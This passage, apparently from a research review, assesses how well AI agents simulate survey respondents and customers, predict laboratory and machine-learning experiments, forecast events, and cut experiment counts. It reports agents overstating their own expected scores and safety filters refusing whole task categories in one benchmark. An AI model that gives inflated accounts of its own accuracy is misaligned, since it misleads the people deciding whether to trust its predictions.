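Variation in people's answers is hard to simulate for another reason. If 60% of people with a certain profile would say yes, a model that gives the most likely answer for each of them will say yes every time and miss the other 40%. In Park and colleagues' study, the standard deviation of answers simulated from demographics was 70% of that of the real answers. Adding interviews and survey answers raised this to 87%.

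The missing variety matters when a few people can stop a plan. Suppose the town has 10,000 residents, their opposition to the treatment follows a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations above the average will go to court. About 228 residents would do so. A simulation with 70% of the real standard deviation would contain only about 21 of them, and one with 87% would contain about 108.

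Realistic simulated answers don't guarantee that an agent has estimated an effect correctly. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, simulated 59,508 people from 62 countries who had taken part in an experiment on climate messages. Three small, older models predicted individual answers almost as well as standard regressions fitted to human data, but their errors about the messages' effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers often increased the errors. For one model, the error about what people would do rose from 8 to 44 percentage points.

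### Simulated customers

Developers already rely on simulated people to test AI agents. In τ-bench, a test of customer service, one model plays a customer who wants to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent under test has to help. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced the simulated customers with 451 real people on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Simulated customers tended to give all the details at once, stay polite and quietly work around the agent's mistakes. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's.

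More capable models didn't reliably simulate customers more realistically. A prompt based on the study's own findings made a simulator more human in some ways, but lowered its overall similarity to people from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human participants were also playing a role, so customers who have really lost their luggage might be harder still.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulated customers can either understate or overstate an agent's success rate with people. The study used 18 τ-bench tasks, spread evenly from those on which the agent had always failed with a simulated customer to those on which it had always succeeded, so the simulated success rate averaged 50%. With Americans as the customers, the average was 45%. The gaps were larger at particular simulated success rates. On tasks the agent had always failed in simulation, it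 succeeded 31% of the time with people, and on tasks where its simulated rate was 60%, it succeeded only 39% of the time.

Part of the first difference is probably luck. Each task had only five simulated runs, and an agent with a 30% chance of success will fail all five about 17% of the time. The simulation was also less accurate for some groups than others, with an average error of 12 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

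### Real stakes and people who adapt

Unlike answering a survey, going along with a plan can put people's money, time or reputation at risk. Park and colleagues also had participants play five economic games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. The interviews didn't help predict their choices. On a scale from 0 to 1, simulations built from interviews and surveys were off by 0.29 on average, about the same as predicting the average choice for everyone (0.28). When people played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their original ones by 0.21. The simulated players' choices were too close to those that would earn them the most.

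Models also seem to overstate how closely people's actions follow their opinions. In the data that Li and Ji used, the correlation between people's beliefs about climate change and what they did about it was only 0.11. In one model's simulations, it was between 0.39 and 0.75, depending on the prompt. A simulated resident who cares about the lake will therefore probably stop fertilising, even though a real resident who cares just as much might continue because they want a green lawn.

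*Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025), however, used language models to predict the outcomes of 276 economics experiments that tested behaviour in everyday settings, with 78% accuracy. Predictions were less accurate for experiments involving ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. This suggests that models can predict real behaviour to some extent, as well as opinions, though their training data may have included some of these experiments.

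None of these studies tests what happens when people learn of a plan and adapt to it. Participants in a survey experiment read a text and answer alone, whereas residents will discuss the town's letter, notice whether their neighbours follow it, and change their minds. Garden companies may start a campaign of their own. A new policy can also break the patterns that a model learned from the past. Opponents are even harder to predict, because they benefit from doing what the planner doesn't expect and could use the same model to work out what the planner expects.

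Even people who support a plan can react in ways that undermine it. If the town announces that it will ban fertiliser in May, some residents who favour the ban may spread twice as much in April.

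## Tests of predicting experiments and events in advance

Most of the models that simulated survey participants answered from the prompt alone. An agent planning an experiment could read papers, write code and run simulations first. To measure how much that helps, researchers need experiments whose results they know and the agent doesn't.

### Ranking experiments by a hidden result

Tu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Science Prediction Universe*, built 116 prediction tasks in chemistry, materials science, biology and medicine. In each task, the agent reads the set-up of several real laboratory experiments and has up to eight hours to rank them by their result. It can search the web, install scientific software and run simulations on a graphics processor, but it can't run the experiments and gets no feedback on its early rankings. In one task, the agent ranks 13 chemical reactions that differ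 only in one additive by how much of the desired product they yield.

One hundred of the tasks are public and come from papers published in Nature journals between January 2025 and August 2026. The other 16 come from unpublished experiments at partner laboratories, so their results cannot be in any model's training data or be found by search.

The score is Spearman's rank correlation. A perfect ranking scores 1, an exactly reversed one scores −1, and random rankings average 0. If *n* is the number of experiments and *d* is the difference between an experiment's true rank and the agent's, then without ties:

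score = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) ÷ (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Suppose the lake agent ranks five products by how much phosphorus they remove, from the least to the most:

| Product | Measured rank | Agent's rank | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 10, so the score is 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. The agent identified the two best products but swapped their order, and it ranked the worst three in reverse.

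A random ranking of so few products could easily get the same score, since 27 of the 120 possible orders score at least 0.5. Tu and colleagues therefore scored 4,000 random rankings for every task and set a chance threshold that only 5% of them exceed. The median threshold is 0.44, but it is above 0.7 for tasks with fewer than seven experiments.

### Better than chance, but not reliable

The team tested 12 models, one of them at two levels of effort. These are some of the results on the public tasks, with averages adjusted for the fact that the models completed different tasks:

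| Model | Tasks scored | Adjusted mean score | Tasks above the chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44 | 0.478 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, medium effort | 100 | 0.431 | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99 | 0.424 | 52% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 100 | 0.409 | 50% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 94 | 0.308 | 37% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 98 | 0.239 | 34% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 98 | 0.227 | 36% |

The best average is therefore about as good as the lake agent's ranking of the five products. The median run ordered 64% of all pairs of experiments correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The highest-scoring models are clearly better than most of the lowest-scoring ones, but the differences among the top six are too small to confirm with one run per task. Opus 5.5's lead is also hard to interpret because the model completed fewer than half of the tasks.

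On the unpublished experiments, 12 of the 13 agents ranked significantly better than chance. The agents that completed enough tasks for a meaningful average had average scores between 0.21 and 0.41. This is the best evidence that the agents can predict something about experiments, rather than just remembering or looking up the answers. But scores varied greatly between tasks. The agents averaged 0.62 when ranking ten sets of conditions for making a sulphur compound, but about zero when ranking versions of an antibody fragment that differed in a single amino acid.

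### What the agents did with eight hours

Running GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort instead of medium made a typical run 4.8 times as long and 5.3 times as expensive. The average score was 0.022 lower, which could easily be due to chance, and the uncertainty range rules out a gain of more than 0.031.

The run records show that at maximum effort, the model usually wrote its first complete ranking about a quarter of the way through. The medium-effort run on the same task would normally have finished by then, with a ranking about as accurate. In the maximum-effort run, the model spent much of the remaining time revising, but when it swapped two experiments, it put them in the right order no more often than random swaps would have.

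Other agents didn't gain from revising either. In the 317 runs where the agent submitted a different ranking from its first, the score changed by an average of 0.001.

Tu and colleagues also looked for methods associated with higher scores and detected none. Agents chose their own methods, so this comparison can only reveal associations. Average scores were almost the same whether or not agents ran simulations or fetched papers. Runs that used the graphics processor lasted a median of 4.9 hours, compared with 1 hour for the others, but scored at most slightly better.

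The choice of what to calculate mattered a great deal on individual tasks. In one task, agents ranked eight boron-containing dyes by the share of absorbed light they give off again. All 13 agents spent between 4.7 and 8 hours on quantum-chemical calculations. Five ranked the dyes mainly by how easily they lose absorbed energy without emitting light, and scored between 0.55 and 0.88. Four ranked them mainly by how strongly they emit light, and scored between −0.50 and 0.17. Both quantities affect the result, but differences in the energy losses evidently decided the order of these eight dyes.

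A short run can beat a long one if it starts from the right idea. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the cheapest model in the test, scored 0.81 on a task about 11 types of cell growing together under several drugs, while the next best agent scored 0.66. In under 15 minutes, it looked up each cell type's mutations and predicted that each drug would mainly reduce the cells whose growth depends on the drug's target.

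For each experiment, an agent typically computed several proxies that might stand in for the result, such as an energy, and combined them with weights it chose. It then often varied the weights at random to see how much the ranking changed. This checks whether the answer depends on the weights, but not whether the proxies are closely related to the measured result. A proxy can be computed correctly and still predict the result poorly, as with the A-Lab's stability calculations.

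### Agents that agree and are wrong together

A ranking that several agents reach separately may still be wrong. Using the same rank correlation as for the scores, Tu and colleagues found that the agents' rankings had an average correlation of 0.52 with one another but only 0.33 with the measurements.

Some of this agreement comes from a shared habit of assuming that a result always rises or always falls as a quantity increases. When experiments differed in a quantity such as temperature, a quarter of the submitted rankings followed the order of that quantity almost exactly, compared with 11% of the measured rankings. In one task, the agents ranked how strongly a strain sensor responds at four temperatures. Ten of the 13 ranked the responses in order of temperature and scored either 0.22 or −0.22. Opus 5.5 put 900 °C last because it expected the material to change above about 800 °C, and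 scored 0.98.

The habit is probably less harmful in ordinary research than these results suggest. Tu and colleagues deliberately avoided experiments whose results rise or fall steadily, because an agent could do well on them by extending a trend. Many real dose–response questions are of that kind.

The average of the agents' rankings scored better than a typical single agent's ranking, but averaging can't do much to correct an assumption that all the agents make.

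The agents were also poor judges of their own work. In the 63 reports where the agent stated what score it expected, the median expected score was 0.61 and the median actual score was 0.49. On average, the expected score was 0.20 too high. Agents that expected a high score hardly did better than agents that expected a low one (the correlation was 0.13), so subtracting 0.20 from every expected score wouldn't help a laboratory decide which rankings to use. Only about one report in 18 stated an expected score, and the agents in the other reports may have been better or worse judges.

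### One set of electrolytes, two measurements

Two of the unpublished tasks involve solutions of a lithium salt in a single solvent, as in a battery's electrolyte. In one, the agents ranked ten such solutions by how well they conduct electricity. All 13 agents scored between 0.89 and 0.95 without running an experiment or having a published result to copy.

In the other task, the agents ranked eight of the solutions by their electrochemical window, the range of voltages the liquid can withstand without breaking down. The 12 agents with a score got between −0.55 and 0.07, with an average of −0.35. If they had been guessing independently, the average would have been near zero and about half would have scored above zero, so they probably shared an assumption that was wrong for these solutions.

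A likely explanation is that conductivity depends mostly on a few well-documented properties of the solvent, such as viscosity, while the measured window depends on which chemical reaction starts first at the electrode, and perhaps on impurities and details of the test. A laboratory that checked the agents on conductivity and then trusted them on the window would have done worse than choosing at random, so an agent's accuracy on one property of a system is weak evidence about its accuracy on another.

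### What the rules leave out

The instructions forbid agents from using the original study or any results from experiments of the same type. For example, an agent ranking additives for a reaction can't look up how the same additives performed in a closely related reaction. Under this rule, the lake agent couldn't read about what happened when other towns dosed their lakes, which is the best evidence it has.

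The rule is sensible because agents might otherwise find the answers, but it means that the scores apply to cases without a usable close precedent, where an agent has to reason from mechanisms and more distant evidence. Agents would probably do better on an ordinary question in a well-studied field.

Tu and colleagues recorded every search and checked afterwards for forbidden pages instead of blocking them. In 110 of the 1,300 public runs, a tool returned something that identified the original study, and 42% of the reports included a disclosure that the model had recalled some relevant result. Runs with such an identifier scored slightly higher than comparable runs, by 0.053, but the evidence for a real difference is weak.

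The team also chose many of the public tasks partly for their difficulty, judged mainly from trial runs by GPT-6 Astra. This may have lowered that model's scores, but it can't be the only reason for the modest results, since nobody used model scores to choose the unpublished experiments, and scores on those were no higher.

Safety refusals complicate comparisons between models. A filter meant to prevent biological misuse caused Opus 5.5 to refuse 56 of the 100 public tasks and Claude Fable 5.1 to refuse 69. Both refused every medicine task, so most of the tasks behind Opus 5.5's average of 0.478 are in materials science. The refused tasks were about as hard as the rest for the other agents, so the refusals may not have distorted Opus 5.5's average much, but nobody knows how it would have done in medicine.

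Luck also affects individual results. When GPT-6 Astra ranked a set of underwater adhesives five times, its scores ranged from 0.24 to 0.98. Most of the difference came from the order of three designs, which two runs got right and two got exactly backwards.

### Knowing what can't be predicted

Human experts aren't necessarily better than models at predicting experiments, but they may be better at knowing when they can't. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 multiple-choice, free-form and numerical questions about physics, biology and chemistry experiments published after March 2025. The researchers turned off web search so that the models couldn't find the papers.

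The 15 models tested answered 14–26% of the questions correctly. Experts answering questions in their own subfields got about 20%. These scores are low partly because most questions were not multiple-choice. The other 40% had three or four options each, so someone who guessed on those and got everything else wrong would score around 10–13%. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and newer ones may do better.

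Experts and models also rated how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time when they thought prediction was impossible and about 80% of the time when they thought it was very feasible. Models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their feasibility ratings, and their confidence ratings were hardly better at indicating which predictions were right.

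This difference matters more than the averages. Suppose an expert is right about 80% of the questions in one group, which makes up a fifth of the total, and 5% of the rest. Her overall success rate is only 20%, but a laboratory could act on her predictions in the first group and run experiments for the other questions. It could not do this with a model that is right 20% of the time on every kind of question, because no group of its predictions would be reliable enough.

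Sehwag and colleagues found that the experts' ratings indicated which questions the models would get right, while the models' own ratings were useless. As a partial remedy, the lake town could ask an ecologist whether a question is predictable before it relies on an agent's answer. This takes much less of the ecologist's time than working out the answer.

The researchers also tested how much background reading might help. When experts selected the relevant facts from earlier papers and added them to the question, accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points on average. The improvement was usually smaller when they left out facts the model already knew, so reminding a model of what it knows seems to help. Most models did worse with background notes they wrote from memory than with no notes. An agent that searches also has to choose which facts are relevant, and this result suggests that choosing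 badly can cancel the benefit of reading. But the test doesn't show that search is harmful, because the models writing notes weren't reading papers.

### Predicting machine-learning experiments

Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, tested predictions about a system that a model can inspect much more closely. They started with programs for eight old machine-learning competitions, such as identifying dog breeds from photographs. Three language models proposed and made 288 changes to the programs, and the researchers measured the new scores. Five models then predicted those scores from the task, the old program and its score, the idea for the change, and the exact code changes, without being able to run anything.

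The main measure was *R*², the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with another accounts for, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest at 0.49, then Fable 5.1 at 0.41 and GPT-6 Astra at 0.38. Two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scored 0.18 and 0.13.

In 82% of cases, Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the change would help or hurt. This figure may slightly overstate its ability, because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse, and such ideas may be easier to recognise than promising ones that happen to fail. In practice, researchers seldom need to judge ideas that were meant to fail.

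Accuracy also varied by task. Opus 5.5's *R*² was 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but 0.39 for dog breeds, and GPT-6 Astra's ranged from 0.02 to 0.81. As with the electrolytes, average accuracy over many tasks can be a poor predictor of accuracy on a new one.

Models' predictions about their own ideas were no more optimistic than other models' predictions about those ideas. This is mildly reassuring about agents evaluating their own plans, but the ideas were small changes to a program, not plans that an agent had worked on for a long time.

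Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate the size of large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. But an uncertain forecaster should underestimate changes that turn out to be large. Suppose an idea is equally likely to add 1 or 3 points. The best forecast is 2, which is too low whenever the idea adds 3.

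Someone using the forecasts needs to know the reverse, which is how large the actual change is on average when the model predicts a change of 2. This can be calculated from the published figures, because the slope of predictions against outcomes multiplied by the slope of outcomes against predictions equals *R*². For Opus 5.5, *R*² is 0.49 and the first slope is 0.61, so the second is 0.49 ÷ 0.61 = 0.80, and a predicted gain of 2 corresponds to an average actual gain of about 1.6. For the other models, the second slope is between 0.62 and 0.72. All five slopes are below 1, so by this measure all five models exaggerate, as GPT-4 did when it predicted survey experiments.

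### Why more effort helped in one study and not the other

More reasoning improved the three strongest models' machine-learning predictions. Between the lowest and highest reasoning settings, *R*² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1, and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. The two open models didn't improve.

GPT-6 Astra gained nothing from extra effort in the laboratory tasks, where the results ruled out a gain in correlation of more than 0.031. Its rise in *R*² from 0.28 to 0.38 corresponds to a rise in correlation from about 0.53 to about 0.62, a gain of about 0.09. The contrast is too large to ignore, even though the two studies use slightly different kinds of correlation.

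The results may differ partly because the studies compared different settings. Bansal and colleagues compared low effort with maximum, while Tu and colleagues compared medium with maximum. If most of the benefit comes between low and medium effort, Tu and colleagues' laboratory study would not have measured it.

The predictors also had different information. A program and its data determine its score almost exactly. The models couldn't see all of the data, but they could see the code, and working out the effects of a change to it takes mostly computation. But the description of a new electrolyte leaves out facts that decide the result, such as which reaction starts first, and reasoning about the description can't supply them.

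The laboratory agents could have found some of those facts by searching, but GPT-6 Astra searched the web no more often at maximum effort than at medium effort. It wrote more code and revised more, so most of its extra work went into processing information it already had.

The two open models' results suggest that a model can also fail to benefit because it isn't good enough at the reasoning.

### Forecasting world events

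Agents compare much better with people at forecasting events such as elections and interest rates. A forecasting agent typically searches like a deep-research agent, then combines the answers of several models into a probability. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asked one whether the rate of respiratory infections in the United States will halve by 2040. Within two minutes it had started three sub-agents and read 16 websites, and after five minutes it gave a probability of 7%.

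Long-range forecasts take a long time to check, so tests use questions that can be answered sooner. If the event has already happened, a search can return a later page that reveals the answer. *AI forecasting in 2026* gives such leaks as one reason to distrust several papers that claimed an AI had matched the best human forecasters. Newer tests avoid these leaks by collecting forecasts before the events happen.

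ForecastBench tests predictions of future events. Half of its questions come from regularly published data, such as share prices, and half from prediction markets, where people bet on events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptionally good forecasting records. In July 2026, the leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters overall. It ranked above them on the market questions, but the difference was too small to show that it was better.

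Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while the AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the outcome because it sells forecasts by superforecasters, but the criticism is fair. The institute itself lists the old human data as a caveat and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

The forecasting platform Metaculus makes a more direct comparison, in which AI systems and its professional forecasters answer the same questions in the same season. When Metaculus (2026) launched its current benchmark in February, it projected that AI systems could pass the professionals by mid-2027. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the ten best bots scored against a team of professionals:

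| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

A score of 0 would mean that the teams did equally well. The difference in the last two seasons is too small to distinguish from chance. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

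AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026), an AI system won it for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth. Winning one season takes some luck, but luck is a less likely explanation for three AI systems finishing in the top five.

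### How much comes from looking things up

A forecaster quoted in Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) thinks AI systems have worse judgment than people but make up for it with research. An agent he worked with read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board to answer one question, and followed Vatican newsletters to answer another. He estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He works with a company that makes such agents, so his estimate isn't independent.

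The contribution of search to accuracy is harder to isolate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) estimates that ordinary models are about six months behind systems built specially for forecasting, but that gap also includes the benefits of combining several models and of better instructions.

ForecastBench provides a cleaner measurement of the value of one particular piece of information. For every market question, forecasters can see the market's price from ten days before their forecast is due, which is roughly the probability that the people betting gave the event. The institute also runs some models without the price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared the results on an index that starts from the average squared error, or Brier score. If a forecast is 80% and the event happens, the squared error is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't happen, it is 0.8² =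 0.64. The index is:

index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted Brier score))

The adjustment allows for the difficulty of the questions. Always saying 50% gives an index of 50, and perfect forecasts give 100. As of August 2026, the scores on market questions were:

| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| The institute's own models, without the market price | 51.5 |
| The institute's own models, with the price | 68.1 |
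| Anyone who simply submits the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's best system | 76.6 |

The institute's own models improved by more than 16 points when they were shown a single number. Without it, they did hardly better than always saying 50%, and even with it they did worse than if they had copied it. These models lack the tools of the leading systems, so the table doesn't show how much search helps Cassi's system.

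Of the 527 entries that Dominus tested, 442 did significantly worse than the market price, and none was demonstrably better once he allowed for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. So on market questions, much of an AI system's apparent foresight may come from finding what other people already expect. This is still a good use of search, but it requires that many people have already bet on the same question.

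### Events and one's own actions

A good record of forecasting world events is weaker evidence that an agent can predict the effect of something it plans to do. Suppose an agent is very good at forecasting whether the town will issue an algae warning in August. It can search for this year's measurements of the lake as they come out and count how many of the last twenty summers had a warning. If the town then asks what will happen after the first ever dose of the chemical, no measurement of the treated lake exists yet, and none of the twenty summers included a dose. There is no prediction market price either, especially if the town hasn't announced its plan.

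Phrasing the question as a conditional doesn't solve the problem. The second Astral Codex Ten article gives the example of forecasting whether the economy will be bad if the Democrats win an election. A bad economy could itself be the reason they win, so even an accurate forecast would be about what Pearl calls seeing (which things occur together) rather than doing (what an action would cause).

Current agents may also be worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this in about 2025 and found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions. Experts there expected gradual improvement but thought in November 2026 that the systems were still behind the best human forecasters.

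In principle, an agent could get from conditional forecasts to causal ones by accounting for more of the circumstances. For example, it could forecast the economy after a victory for each party while holding the earlier state of the economy, wars and other factors fixed. Ten factors with two possible values each make 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations, which is far too many for a person to work through but would take an AI only a moderate amount of computation. The result would still be wrong if an important factor were missing from the list.

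Causal forecasts are also difficult to test, because the town can't observe the same August both with and without the dose. An election forecaster can build a record from hundreds of questions and use it to correct its confidence. An agent that makes one plan for one lake has no such record for that plan, and a record from other kinds of questions may not carry over, as the electrolyte example shows.

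To get around this, researchers at the institute are using Freeciv, a strategy game in which players develop a civilisation. They can load a saved game, change one decision, and play on many times from the same point to measure the decision's actual effect and compare it with an agent's forecast. The game is far simpler than the real world, but it should at least show how much less accurate agents are at conditional and causal forecasts than at ordinary ones.

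## How many real experiments the substitutes can save

A prediction too unreliable to replace an experiment can still reduce the number of experiments a laboratory has to run. It can make each measurement more informative or help choose which candidates to measure.

### Correcting many predictions with a few measurements

Suppose officials want to know how much of the phosphorus in a region's 1,000 small lakes one dose would remove on average. An agent can predict the result for every lake with little compute, but its predictions may be biased, and as with a biased simulator, making more of them won't remove the bias. The officials could instead dose a few lakes and use only those results. This avoids the bias, but an average from so few lakes is imprecise.

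Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, combine the two approaches. The region doses a random sample of lakes, measures the results, and compares them with the agent's predictions. For an average, the method amounts to:

estimate = measured average + (average prediction for all lakes − average prediction for the measured lakes)

Suppose the region doses 20 lakes and finds that the chemical removed 47% of the phosphorus on average. The agent had predicted an average of 62% for those 20 lakes and 60% for all 1,000, which suggests that the 20 were slightly easier to treat than the rest. The estimate for all 1,000 is therefore 47 + (60 − 62) = 45%. The predictions are about 15 points too high, but this bias is in both predicted averages, so it cancels.

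The sample of dosed lakes has to be random, or at least representative. If the region doses only deep lakes near a road, the agent's bias on those lakes may differ from its bias on the rest, in which case the two won't cancel.

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues tried the method on six datasets for which they already had the measurements, hiding most of them. In one, they estimated how much of the Amazon rainforest had disappeared between 2000 and 2015. Checking a parcel of land often takes a field visit, but a program can predict the result from satellite images. To show that there had been any deforestation, they needed 35 labelled parcels without the predictions and 21 with them, or 40% fewer. Across the six problems, the reduction ranged from 15% for a question about gene expression to 60% for one about protein structure. When they treated the predictions as measurements, the range given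 by the margin of error never included the true value.

The original method can do worse than ignoring the predictions if they are poor, and it can fail to benefit from good ones. Suppose every prediction is twice the real value, much as GPT-4 exaggerated the effects in survey experiments. If the sampled lakes are 2 points better than average, their predictions are 4 points higher. The method then subtracts 4 points when it should subtract 2, so the error is as large as before, in the other direction. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) solves this by multiplying the correction by a number λ estimated from the data. Here λ would be 0.5. For useless predictions it would be close to 0, which leaves the measured average almost unchanged.

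### What one measurement is worth

The saving depends on the correlation ρ between predictions and outcomes. A straight-line relationship with the predictions accounts for a share ρ² of the variation in the outcomes. If predictions are free and unlimited, the region already knows the average of that part, and it needs measurements only for the rest. With *n* measurements and an outcome variance of σ², the variance of the estimate falls from σ²/*n* to σ²(1 − ρ²)/*n*. Each real measurement is therefore worth 1/(1 − ρ²) measurements made without predictions:

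| Correlation ρ | Value of one measurement | Measurements needed to match 100 without predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 1.3 | 77 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 | 51 |
| 0.92 | 6.5 | 16 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 2 |

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that this limits any method of estimating an average that is unbiased in large samples, once the predictions are rescaled to fit the outcomes as well as possible. Only very accurate predictions save most of the real experiments.

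The table is a best case because it assumes unlimited predictions. In an example from *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026), a language model's ratings have a ρ² of 0.70 with human ratings. A study with 2,000 model ratings needs 65 human ratings, but a study with 400 model ratings needs about 100.

Researchers have measured correlations similar to the first three. Tu and colleagues report an average of 0.478 for the best model at ranking laboratory experiments, and the agents' rankings of electrolytes by conductivity typically have a correlation of about 0.92. But these are rank correlations, and the formula needs the ordinary correlation between predicted and measured values. Suppose an agent predicts 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for five products, and the measurements are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 100. The rank correlation is 1, which would make a measurement worth infinitely many, but the ordinary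 correlation is about 0.72, which makes it worth 2.1.

An average over tasks also hides large differences between them. If an agent's correlation is 0 on one task and 0.96 on another, the average of 0.48 gives a figure of 1.3, but a measurement is worth 1 on the first task and nearly 13 on the second. The value of 0.7 is better supported, because it is the square root of the *R*² of 0.49 that Bansal and colleagues measured for predicted changes to machine-learning programs. However, it also combines tasks on which the model did very well with tasks on which the same model did rather badly.

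To save experiments on an intervention, the agent has to predict the difference the intervention makes. Chen, Guo and Li show that when researchers measure the same subjects before and after a treatment, the relevant correlation is between the predicted and actual *changes*. An agent that knows which lakes are greenest, but not how they respond to the chemical, may predict phosphorus levels very well and still save no experiments on the effect of a dose.

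Some researchers instead ask how much data a model's existing knowledge is worth. *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (2026) defines a model's "equivalent sample size" as the amount of real data an ordinary algorithm would need to predict as well as the model. This amount is fixed, so it matters less as real data accumulate, whereas a good correlation makes every new measurement more valuable.

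The lake town would gain little from either kind of saving if it wants to know only about its own lake. Predictions can reduce the number of experiments from 100 to 51, but the town needs only one and would still have to run it in full.

### Choosing what to test

A town that wants the best product doesn't need to know how well the products work on average. Suppose there are 100 products, and the shares of phosphorus they remove follow a bell curve with an average of 40% and a standard deviation of 10 points. The best will typically be about 25 points above average, at 65%. If the agent's predictions also follow a bell curve, its top-ranked product will on average achieve a fraction ρ of that gain. With ρ = 0.7, it will remove 40 + 0.7 × 25 = 57.5%.

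Using this model, Bansal and colleagues estimate that the change Claude Opus 5.5 ranks highest should bring about 70% of the gain from the best change available, compared with 62% for GPT-6 Astra and 36% for Kimi K3. These percentages are probably too high for ordinary research, because half of the changes were meant to make the program worse.

The town can do better by testing a shortlist. These are approximate shares of the best product's gain when there are 100 candidates and the tests are accurate:

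| Correlation ρ | Take the top-ranked product untested | Test the top ten and keep the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 0% | 61% |
| 0.48 | 48% | 88% |
| 0.7 | 70% | 95% |
| 0.92 | 92% | over 99% |

With ρ = 0.48, testing ten products chosen using the agent's predictions finds as good a product as testing more than 40 chosen at random. When the aim is to estimate an average, the same predictions make each measurement worth only 1.3 measurements made without them. Predictions that are much too weak to settle a question can therefore be very useful for deciding what to test, because the tests catch most of the mistakes. The model assumes that the agent's errors are normally distributed, so it leaves out the rare, very large errors that can mislead a planner in a simulator.

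### Google's Co-Scientist

Co-Scientist is a group of agents, built on Google's Gemini models, that search the literature, propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues used it to look for approved drugs that might also treat acute myeloid leukaemia, an aggressive blood cancer (*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026).

Cancer specialists reviewed the 30 highest-ranked candidates and chose five for laboratory tests, and three of the five inhibited leukaemia cells. The team then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia, and experts picked the top three. One of them, KIRA6, worked.

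The team tested the drugs on four lines of leukaemia cells and on TK6, a line of cells without the disease. KIRA6 halved the growth of one leukaemia line at 10 nanomolar, which is promising because TK6 required 180. But two of the other leukaemia lines required 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so KIRA6 was more toxic to TK6 than to those. The two failed drugs had little effect on the line that required 1,750 nanomolar, though KIRA6 was also weakest there.

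Co-Scientist also proposed seven drug combinations. In one leukaemia cell line, most worked better than expected from the drugs' separate effects. In another, results were mixed, and some drugs interfered with each other.

In a separate project, Co-Scientist suggested targets for treating liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. Guan, Inchai and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted Drug Re-purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis*, tested drugs on small clusters of human liver cells, and two of the three that the system had recommended reduced the scarring. The later version of the paper covers 25 drugs. Five worked, including those two, and researchers already knew that the other three were effective.

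Gottweis and colleagues also report that hypotheses improved as the system used more computation on them. They measured this by the system's own tournament rating, averaged over 203 research goals, so the result doesn't show that later hypotheses were more likely to succeed in the laboratory.

### FutureHouse's Robin

Robin, a system from the research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses the results of the experiments it proposes and uses them to suggest the next ones. *Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) applied the system to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. After reviewing 151 papers, the system recommended looking for drugs that help certain cells behind the retina clear debris. It then drew on about 400 papers to propose 30 candidate drugs.

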